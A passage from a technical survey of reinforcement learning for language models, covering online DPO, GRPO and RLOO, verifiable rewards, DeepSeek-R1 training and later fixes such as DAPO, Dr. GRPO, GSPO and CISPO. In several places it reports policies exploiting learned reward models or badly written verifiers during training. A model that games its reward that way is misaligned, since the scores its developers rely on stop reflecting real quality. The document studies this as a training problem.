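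In mathematics, sampling new answers every 100 steps worked as well as sampling them every step, within the margin of error. An engineer who samples less often can generate answers in large parallel batches, without pausing training for each one.

The choice of loss had less effect. Online DPO and GRPO showed no statistically significant difference in mathematics. DPO scored higher on both chat benchmarks in the table, but GRPO beat it on Arena-Hard by 54.3 to 50.4 when GPT-4o was the judge. The chat scores also depend on the reward model, which Lanchantin and colleagues used both to provide the training signal and to select the checkpoint for testing. The comparison covers only one 8-billion-parameter model. It also doesn't show how GRPO performs with older answers, because they ran it only on fully fresh ones.

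### When rounds feed on each other

Sampling from the policy also creates a feedback loop, because the answers it favors in one round dominate the data it learns from in the next. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyzed many rounds of IPO mathematically. In their model, λ sets the share of answers that come from the current policy, and α sets how closely the reference model follows that policy. At α = 0 the reference model never changes, and at α = 1 it is the latest policy.

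One danger arises when preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier example where A, B and C each beat the next 70% of the time. Equal probabilities are the sensible result, but after a small disturbance the policy never settles there if

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

where a is the margin above 50%, here 0.2. With a fixed reference model, β = 0.1 and only fresh answers, the left side is 1.33, so the policy keeps shifting its favor from one answer to another. If half the answers come from a fixed set, the left side is 0.33 and the policy settles. If the reference model is always the latest policy, mixing in old answers reduces the instability but cannot remove it.

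When preferences are consistent, the policy risks collapsing onto a single answer instead. The four-answer example shows how a moving reference model contributes to this. At β = 1, the best policy gives a correct answer 73% of the time, and further rounds with the original reference model don't change that. If each round instead measures drift from the previous round's policy, the figure rises to 88% in the second round and 95% in the third. Although β stays the same, three rounds move the policy as far from the original reference model as one round at a third of that β. The extra movement helps here because the rewards are right, but with a flawed reward model it would amplify the flaws.

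Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ends up giving only the top-ranked answer if the reference model fully tracks the policy. A partly fixed reference model prevents total collapse, but the policy can still nearly collapse if it trains mostly on fresh answers at a low β. They confirm both problems in simulations built from human ratings, with 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 consistent ones, and derive similar results for DPO.

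Those simulations didn't use a language model. Each ran for 3,000 rounds on four possible answers, whereas Meta used six rounds for Llama 3. The theory is better read as a suggestion to raise β, mix in older answers, or keep the reference model fixed if an iterative run becomes unstable or repetitive. It also qualifies Xu and colleagues' advice to let the reference model follow the policy, which may help within one run but cause trouble over many.

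### Sampling or loss?

Nobody can split PPO's advantage over DPO exactly between fresh answers and the loss, because that would require an offline version of PPO, and PPO's loss assumes answers from the current policy or a recent one. The closest substitute is to add fresh answers to DPO first and then change the loss. In Lanchantin and colleagues' results, adding fresh answers to DPO raised scores by 5 points on Math500 and 30 on AlpacaEval 2. Switching from online DPO to GRPO then lowered them by less than 1 point and about 8 points, respectively. GRPO is a different algorithm from PPO but shares its policy-gradient approach, and Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO itself had no advantage once DPO had fresh answers.

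Most of PPO's lead over offline DPO therefore probably came from sampling fresh answers. The best evidence that the loss also mattered comes from Xu and colleagues' safety task, where PPO's answers were more helpful than those of iterative DPO, which also trained on new samples. But iterative DPO had only four rounds of sampling, far fewer than PPO, so even that difference may partly reflect fresher data. The small average gap that Ivison and colleagues found between PPO and DPO doesn't contradict this, because fresh answers help most when the policy has to move far from where it started, and many chat benchmarks may not require that.

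DPO saved computation by dropping the practice of training on the policy's own answers, but within about a year researchers were putting it back into DPO itself. They learned to start with answers from the model being trained, to replace those answers before they get too old, and not to treat ranking accuracy as a sign of good writing. These lessons lasted longer than a preference for any particular loss.

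But fresh answers are only as useful as their labels. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from that model's training data. Ziegler and colleagues had dealt with this in 2019 by collecting new human comparisons during training. Verifiers don't have this problem, so frequent sampling became far more attractive wherever one was available.

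## How does GRPO work, and what changed when rewards became checkable?

DPO's users had good reason to return to training on newly sampled answers, but not to PPO's critic, which is often as large as the policy and needs its own training. In February 2024, two papers showed how to train on new samples without a critic.

### REINFORCE and RLOO

The oldest method of this kind is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. It applies the basic policy gradient, making each whole answer more or less likely according to its reward minus a baseline. The baseline can be as simple as the average of all rewards so far in training.

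RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) gets a better baseline by sampling several answers to the same prompt. The baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the others, which shows how hard the prompt is for the current policy. PPO's critic has to learn to predict this. Lambert traces the idea to the 2019 paper "Buy 4 REINFORCE samples, get a baseline for free!"

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO's safeguards suit a harder problem than fine-tuning. An agent that starts from random weights gets very noisy gradients, and one large update can ruin its policy. After SFT, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its gradients are less noisy. Using a critic's forecasts to reduce the noise further then does more harm than good, because the forecasts add errors of their own.

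They tested this by changing and removing parts of PPO. They set λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the critic, to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase. At λ = 1, the critic only supplies a baseline. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. They also argued that treating each token as a separate action is unnecessary, since the reward model scores only the finished answer.

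They then compared complete methods on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. The figures show how often GPT-4 preferred each method's answers to the reference answers, in percent:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
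| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The gap between RLOO and PPO is probably too large to be typical. With Llama, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues also used no human judges and did not study reward overoptimization. But even REINFORCE with the simplest baseline beat PPO in all three tests, so the results support the narrower claim that a strong starting model can learn well without a critic.

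### GRPO's objective

*DeepSeekMath* arrived at a similar baseline by modifying PPO. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the policy writes a group of G answers to each prompt, and every token in answer i gets the same advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The rest is PPO's clipped objective with a KL penalty:

J = E[average over answers and their tokens of (min(ρA_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · d)]

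As in PPO, ρ is the importance ratio. The average runs first over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group. The last term, d, estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at each token:

d = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

Over many samples, d averages to the same KL divergence as the log ratio that PPO uses, but d is never negative. If a token is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the log ratio is 0.69 and d is 0.19. If it is half as likely, the log ratio is −0.69 and d is 0.31.

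### A group of four answers

Suppose the policy writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The advantages are:

| Method | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.75 | −0.25 |
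| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 |

The RLOO values are exactly 4/3 of those in the row above, and Lambert shows that a similar relation holds for any rewards. If S is the sum of the group's rewards, RLOO's advantage is

r_i − (S − r_i)/(G − 1) = G/(G − 1) · (r_i − S/G)

The factor G/(G − 1) depends only on group size, so a small change in the learning rate cancels it. This also answers the objection that GRPO's mean includes the reward of the answer being judged, when a baseline must not depend on that answer. Without the division by the standard deviation, including that reward only shrinks every advantage by the same factor.

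Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because the divisor varies from prompt to prompt. It is 0.43 when one answer in four is correct and 0.5 when two are, and researchers later disputed whether to divide at all. But dividing does remove the effect of reward scale, which had caused so much trouble in PPO. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which still uses GRPO as its base algorithm, gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. With those rewards, the advantages in the example would still be 1.73 and −0.58.

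If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programs add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.) The group then provides no training signal about the task, although generating it took as much computation as any other. With a critic, the same group could still have provided one. For example, if the critic had predicted a reward of 0.7 and all four answers failed, each would get an advantage of about −0.7.

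Exact ties are rare with a learned reward model, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify meaningless differences between scores. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.00 produce the same advantages as one correct answer and three wrong ones.

### What the first results showed

The first GRPO training, in *DeepSeekMath*, used a learned reward model even though the problems had known answers. It used about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 answers to each, and a β of 0.04. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a set of Chinese problems outside the reinforcement learning data.

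The policy took only one gradient step on each batch, so every importance ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. In practice, this first version of GRPO was REINFORCE with a group baseline and a KL penalty.

Wrong answers proved useful in training. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better than a method that sampled fresh answers and imitated only the correct ones. Ahmadian and colleagues similarly found that, with the same number of samples, RLOO always beat a method that imitated only the highest-scoring answer.

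The informative comparison with PPO came a year later in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at the common value of 0.95, but nearly matched it with λ at 1. This agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' experiment, and answer length helps explain it. With λ at 0.95, the training signal for the early tokens of a long answer depends on the critic's forecasts, which are hard to get right when the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote first.

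GRPO's advantage over well-tuned PPO was therefore mainly practical. It saved the memory and computation needed for a second large network, and it removed the search for a good λ. But it gives every token in an answer the same credit, so a sound first step in an answer that later goes wrong becomes less likely along with the mistake. *DeepSeekMath* tried using a reward model to score each step of the reasoning, which worked better than a single score at the end. This required a learned reward model, however, which the next experiments with reasoning avoided.

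### Replacing the reward model with a check

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) its name and used about 30,000 prompts of three kinds. For GSM8K problems, a program took the last number in the answer and compared it with the solution. For MATH problems, it looked for the final result in several possible formats. The remaining prompts contained constraints on the form of the answer, and a separate function checked each one.

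They ran this stage after SFT and DPO, with PPO as the algorithm, and the gains were modest:

| Tülu 3 | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval (following constraints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before and after | 84.3 → 87.6 | 42.0 → 43.7 | 81.1 → 82.4 |
| 70B, before and after | 93.5 → 93.5 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 82.6 → 83.2 |
| 405B, before and after | 94.2 → 95.5 | 59.9 → 67.3 | 85.0 → 86.0 |

Adding the reward model's score to the verifier's gave worse results on GSM8K than using the verifier alone, and noisier results overall. When a program can check whether an answer is right, adding a learned score mostly adds error.

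### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues gave the verifier a much larger role. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped SFT because they thought human examples might limit the kinds of reasoning the model would try. They used a short template to prompt the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted checks, one for a correct result and one for the required format.

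DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. That comes to about 5.3 million answers, some twenty times as many as in InstructGPT's PPO stage. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though the reward gave no credit for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Longer answers apparently gave the model room to test a result and try another approach, which the verifier rewarded whenever it led to the right answer. When the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, accuracy and length both jumped, which suggests that the old limit had been cutting off answers before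 they reached a solution.

They did not use a neural reward model for reasoning because, in their experience, the policy learns to exploit one during large-scale training, and retraining it takes a lot of computation. A rule that checks final results stays accurate however much the policy changes, though a policy can sometimes exploit a badly written verifier too. Such a rule seems to explain the long, productive run better than GRPO does, since well-tuned PPO nearly matched GRPO in their comparison. The strength of the base model also mattered.

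### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make a usable product, the researchers alternated SFT with reinforcement learning. These are scores in percent after each stage, with AlpacaEval 2 as the measure of general chat:

| Model | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
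| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning from the base model | 77.9 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT of the base model on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with verifiers | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT of the base model on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with verifiers and reward models | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

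The first SFT stage made the model much better at chat and much worse at competition mathematics, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. During reinforcement learning, an additional reward for the share of words in the intended language kept answers in one language but slightly lowered programming scores. The researchers then sampled answers from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and used about 600,000 of them, together with 200,000 examples of other tasks, to train the base model again. This second SFT stage alone gave an AIME score as high as R1-Zero's, so imitation could pass on skills that one model had gained through reinforcement learning.

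The last stage still depended on learned rewards for general requests, which no program could check. Guo and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 preference pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also matched the overall length of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to favor long ones.

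Even with these precautions, they used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. More steps could lead the policy to exploit the helpfulness model. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, which is the same overoptimization that PPO users had seen. The big gain on AlpacaEval 2 came in this final stage, so the older knowledge about reward models was still useful after RLVR for tasks whose answers can't be checked.

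### What happened to the KL penalty

*DeepSeekMath* moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss so that the advantage depends only on how good the answers are.

Guo and colleagues add a reason that matters more for long reasoning, which is that a penalty inside the reward accumulates over the answer and so discourages long answers. Suppose the policy's drift averages 0.01 per token and β is 0.02. PPO subtracts 0.02 from the reward of a 100-token answer but 2 from that of a 10,000-token answer, which is twice the reward for a correct result. GRPO in its original form averages the penalty over the answer's tokens, so the penalty is only 0.0002 for either answer.

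The penalty also became weaker. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a β of 0.001, one fortieth of *DeepSeekMath*'s, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy. After the first 400 steps, the penalty therefore no longer measured distance from the original model. The researchers wanted to let the policy move far over thousands of steps while limiting how fast it moved.

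Many later recipes dropped the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) both follow DAPO, a revised version of GRPO, in leaving it out to encourage exploration. The main argument is that a policy learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, which the penalty discourages. With a verifier, engineers also don't need the penalty to keep the scores accurate. Dropping it removes the need for the reference model too. PPO-based RLHF keeps four models in memory, GRPO with a verifier keeps two, and GRPO with a verifier and no penalty keeps only the policy.

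There is still a good case for a small KL penalty. When rewards are only 1 or 0, many different policies earn the maximum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the penalty's weight β shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the one that gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference model. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective prevents the policy from always giving the same correct answer.

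Experiments give a second reason to keep the KL penalty. When Lambert and colleagues lowered its coefficient, β, while training on GSM8K, the policy drifted further and its average score across other benchmarks usually fell. The verifier scored mathematics accurately but did not measure the other skills. The penalty can also help on tasks that have no verifier. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained models on such tasks with rewards based on the probability they gave the known answer. Their reasoning tended to shrink to almost nothing, and a stronger KL penalty helped to preserve it.

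An engineer can therefore reasonably set β to zero when training a specialized math model with a reliable verifier. Doing so is riskier when the model must keep its other skills or learn from a reward model.

### What DPO users could put aside

On checkable tasks, engineers no longer needed preference labels, so much of the practical knowledge about DPO no longer applied. This included how to choose a rejected answer, how different the two answers should be, and how to stop the preferred answer from becoming less likely. Engineers also had no reward model to train, update or protect from exploitation. The PPO-era advice on critics remained unused.

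A good SFT model also became less necessary. Tunstall and colleagues had found that DPO alone could not teach a base model the chat format, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve problems without any SFT. But R1-Zero's output was hard to read, and R1 needed SFT stages, which shows that examples were still the easier way to teach a style.

### What returned from the PPO era

Sampling again became a large part of training. Zephyr's DPO training took a few hours on 16 GPUs, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model almost a hundred times as large, trained for about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $202,000. Engineers needed rollout systems to generate answers, score them, and pass them to the training program.

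One very long answer can hold up a whole batch. Guo and colleagues shortened the wait by having the model draft several tokens ahead. Running a program against its tests is also slow, so their system ran the tests while the model was still generating other answers. To save memory, it unloaded each model from the GPUs when that model's phase ended. Lambert and colleagues instead used separate GPUs for generating and training so that neither set had to wait for the other, but this meant the policy always trained on slightly out-of-date answers.

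For R1, the researchers generated 8,192 answers at a time and took 16 gradient steps on them. The model changed with each step, so the answers became out of date and clipping became relevant again. In the first reinforcement learning stage, they used an ε of 10 instead of PPO's usual 0.2. This sets the upper bound on the ratio at 11 and the lower bound at −9, which never applies because a ratio cannot be negative. They report that a smaller ε removed the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a larger one could make training unstable.

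Other old details remained useful with little change. Lambert and colleagues turned off dropout, as Huang and colleagues had. They also kept the penalty for answers that never ended, but raised it from Huang and colleagues' −1 to −10 and gave correct answers a reward of 10.

### Building verifiers

The new skill was writing checks that recognize correct answers in whatever form the model gives them. In mathematics, a check has to extract the model's answer and decide whether it equals the reference answer. When Lambert and colleagues evaluated models on MATH, accepting several answer formats instead of one sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points. During training, a verifier that accepted only one format would have marked those correct answers wrong.

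Checking programs requires test cases. Guo and colleagues collected more than 7,600 competition problems whose official tests were not public, so they had an older DeepSeek model write programs that generated candidate tests. They ran known correct solutions on these tests and discarded any test that a correct solution failed. From the rest, they selected tests that caught known incorrect solutions, since a test that every program passes gives the policy no information.

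The researchers also chose tasks based on what they could check. They left mathematical proofs out of the training data because proofs were hard to verify. They included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, which are easy to check but have only four to eight options, so a random guess earns the reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, while *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correct answers because format rewards can hinder exploration.

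Many reasoning questions have a reference answer, but a program cannot reliably match replies to it because a correct reply can take many forms. A second language model can judge whether they match, but *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) argues that such a judge takes a lot of computing resources and that the policy can learn to exploit it. Its method, VeriFree, trains without explicit verification and so needs no judge. Guo and colleagues faced a different obstacle in software engineering, where they did little reinforcement learning because evaluating each answer took too long.

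### Choosing prompts and the number of answers

Because a group with equal rewards teaches nothing, the difficulty of the prompts matters more in GRPO than it did in PPO. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G answers get the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G:

| Chance of solving the problem | 4 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 85% | 53% |
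| 10% or 90% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.003% | almost 0 |

This explains why GRPO users sample so many answers per prompt. RLOO did well with two or four because a reward model gives almost every answer a different score. With a verifier, four answers to a hard problem will usually all be wrong. Larger groups help, but choosing problems that the policy solves some of the time takes less computation. *Reasoning Curriculum* trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, but it still spends computation generating the groups it discards.

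The right prompts also change as the policy improves. During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, accuracy on the easier MATH problems quickly reached 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90%. At 95% accuracy, a group of 16 answers is entirely correct 44% of the time, so problems that were well chosen at the start gradually stop providing a training signal.

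## What had to be corrected before GRPO worked at scale?

In early 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied GRPO as published to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba. The first run described in *DAPO* (2025) scored 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% after training the same model. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out important details. Over the next year and a half, several groups traced failures like this one to GRPO's formula, the architecture of large models, and the software that generates the answers.

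### Averages that favor long wrong answers

GRPO averages over each answer's tokens before it averages over the group, so every answer has the same total weight, and a token in a long answer counts for less than a token in a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO therefore reinforces short correct answers more strongly per token than long ones. GRPO also penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones, which gives the policy an incentive to make its wrong answers longer.

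Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a fixed length, such as the maximum allowed. DAPO, the algorithm that came out of the ByteDance project, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Suppose one prompt has a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer, another prompt has two 1,000-token answers, and the fixed length is 2,000. Each token then has this weight:

| Averaging | 100-token answer, first prompt | 1,000-token answer, first prompt | Either answer, second prompt |
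|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer (GRPO) | 1/200 | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 |
| Per token (DAPO) | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 | 1/2,000 |
| Fixed length (Dr. GRPO) | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 |

Both corrections weight all tokens within a group equally. With DAPO's version, a token still counts for less when the group's total length is greater, and dividing by a fixed length removes that difference too. The values in the last row are small, but this doesn't matter because a higher learning rate makes up for it.

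Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter. Accuracy was about the same, so the correction mainly saves computation. Some of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers may also have come from GRPO's averaging rather than from better reasoning.

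The mistake predates GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five popular open-source PPO implementations and found that all of them divided the loss by the answer's length, although PPO's formula does not. They guess that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every training sequence has the same length.

Equal weight per token can also cause trouble. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, used it to train a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the ends of the model's answers turned into garbled text late in training. As the engineers raised the length limit, wrong answers grew longer much faster than correct ones, and large updates that lowered token probabilities accumulated near the end of the text. The engineers went partway back to per-answer averaging. They also stopped any answer in which 3,000 tokens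 in a row each had a probability above 0.99, because such certainty usually meant that the model was repeating itself.

### How much hard prompts count

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation. With 16 answers, the standard deviation is 0.24 if one is correct and 0.5 if eight are, so dividing by it gives the first group about twice the weight of the second. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because very hard and very easy prompts count for more than they would if training simply maximized average accuracy.

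It is a bias only relative to that goal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a proof that, with large groups and no clipping, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the solve rate p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 4.6 at a solve rate of 5% and 2 at 50%, so a one-point improvement at 5% counts 2.3 times as much as one at 50%. Someone who cares most about hard problems might want this weighting, but the slope is just as steep at 95%, where little is left to gain.

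The "one number" of the title is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. Discarding those groups can push the baseline far above the true solve rate. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time and writes four answers per group, the remaining groups average 27% correct answers. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of bias without removing it.

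### Lost variety and wasted batches

In the ByteDance team's first runs, the policy's entropy fell quickly. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it collapses, the answers in a group become nearly identical, so GRPO has almost nothing to compare.

The researchers blamed PPO's upper clipping bound. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, because its limit would be 1.08, while a token with a probability of 0.01 stops being pushed up at 0.012. The bound therefore holds back unlikely tokens that could start a new line of reasoning, and the tokens that hit it had probabilities below 0.2 on average. DAPO raises the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 but leaves the lower one at 0.8, because loosening it would let tokens disappear altogether. The difference compounds, so a token that starts at 0.01 and reaches the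 limit in ten successive batches ends at 0.12 instead of 0.06.

DAPO's second change, dynamic sampling, filters out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The program keeps drawing prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that this requires generating more answers. The ByteDance team argues that a few very long answers take up most of the generation time anyway, and that its runs reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling.

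The third change is per-token averaging. The fourth concerns answers that hit the length limit. Many programs score these as wrong, which penalizes sound reasoning for being long. The team first left such answers out of the loss, then added a gradual penalty that is zero up to 16,384 tokens and falls linearly to −1 at 20,480. A correct answer normally scores 1, but one that runs to 18,432 tokens scores 0.5.

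The team added the changes one after another:

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + leaving out truncated answers | 36% |
| + higher upper bound | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + per-token averaging | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

The final score beat DeepSeek's 47% in half as many training steps. The two changes for overlong answers and the change for uninformative groups account for 17 of the 20 points gained. The higher bound and the new averaging, which alter the loss for ordinary answers, account for the other three. The credit each change gets depends on the order in which the changes were added, and AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of one or two points could be due to chance. The researchers kept per-token averaging mostly because it made training more stable.

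### Ratios that jump in mixture-of-experts models

Most of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. This saves computation, but a small change in the weights can send a token to different experts and change its probability abruptly.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single gradient step changed about 10% of the experts that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used for the same answer. This made token-level importance ratios swing widely for reasons unrelated to learning, and GRPO training failed to converge. The Alibaba team first fixed this with Routing Replay, which records the experts the old policy used and makes the new policy use the same ones when computing the ratio. This worked but required extra memory and communication.

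Their replacement, GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), uses a single ratio for the whole answer:

s = (π(y|x) / π_old(y|x))^(1/|y|)

Here |y| is the number of tokens, so s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If four tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.7, 1.1 and 0.9, s is 1.01, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. GSPO then clips or keeps the entire answer. The experiments used narrow bounds of 0.9997 and 1.0004, but in a 1,000-token answer, an s of 1.0004 means that the whole answer has become about 1.5 times as likely.

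GSPO trained the 30-billion-parameter model stably without Routing Replay. It learned faster than a carefully tuned GRPO run that used Routing Replay, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level signal is mostly noise, and that the correction should apply to whole answers because the reward is given to whole answers.

A later experiment supports the clipping more than the theory behind it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model of the same kind using GSPO's clipping, with and without the sequence ratio as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped. The clipping bounds are so tight that nearly every answer that survives has a weight of almost exactly 1, so removing the weight should make little difference. The benefit seems to come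 from discarding answers that the policy has moved too far from.

MiniMax took nearly the opposite approach. Its engineers noticed that GRPO was clipping words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a correction in the reasoning. The base model rarely used these words, so their probability ratios rose sharply after the first gradient step on a batch, and clipping then kept them from contributing to the remaining 15 steps. Raising the upper clipping bound, as in DAPO, did not help enough.

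CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimization) never drops a token. It limits the token's weight instead:

J = average over tokens of sg(min(ρ, c)) · A · log π

The ratio ρ is capped at c, and sg ("stop gradient") means the capped ratio is treated as a constant. Suppose c is 1.2 and a token has a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5. PPO would give that token no gradient, but CISPO gives it one with a weight of 1.2. In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 accuracy in half the steps. The company still used CISPO for the models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

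Oddly, one method improved on GRPO by discarding far more tokens and another by discarding none. Lambert points out that both came from companies training large mixture-of-experts models, where per-token ratios are especially noisy. In both methods, a jump in one token's ratio no longer determines whether that token contributes to learning.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

Even without any gradient steps, the importance ratio may not be 1. Laboratories generate answers with an inference engine, a program built for speed, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. The two rarely assign identical probabilities, even with identical weights. One reason is that computers round, so the order of additions can change the result (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*). In one 4-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is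 3, while 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. Different precision settings and undiscovered bugs add to the mismatch.

MiniMax's engineers found that the mismatch stopped the reward from growing at all. Token probabilities from the two engines had a correlation of only about 0.9. The engineers checked the model layer by layer and traced the problem to the output layer. Computing that layer in 32-bit precision raised the correlation to about 0.99. They had not seen the problem in smaller models of conventional design.

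Asynchronous training, in which generation and training run at the same time, as they did for Tülu 3, widens the gap between the copy of the model that generates answers and the copy being trained. But it avoids waiting for the slowest answer, which is especially useful when a model works as an agent, because some attempts take minutes and others take hours or days. In some asynchronous systems, a long answer can begin under one version of the policy and end under another. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the best limit on this gap was eight training steps. Streaming answers this way reached about the same final accuracy as generating one large batch at a time, with much less computation.

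Engineers can reduce the mismatch at its source in several ways. Besides using 32-bit output layers, they can use a 16-bit format with finer rounding, replay the routing in mixture-of-experts models, or write code whose results don't depend on batch size. Such code takes a lot of work to write and uses the hardware less efficiently. Numerical repairs also don't help with stale answers, so engineers adjust the loss to correct for the mismatch as well.

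The textbook correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each update by p/q, the answer's probability under the trainer divided by its probability under the sampler. This is exact on average but useless for long answers. If each token's ratio is 1.001, the ratio for a 10,000-token answer is about 22,000. Practical methods therefore work token by token and limit the effect of extreme ratios. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the sampler gave it 0.1, the ratio is 3, which truncated importance sampling with a limit of 2 reduces to 2. Masked importance sampling drops a token whose ratio falls outside the permitted range. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes a sequence version that accepts or rejects the whole answer. CISPO's limited weight is also a truncated ratio, so the same line of code can handle both policy changes and differences between engines.

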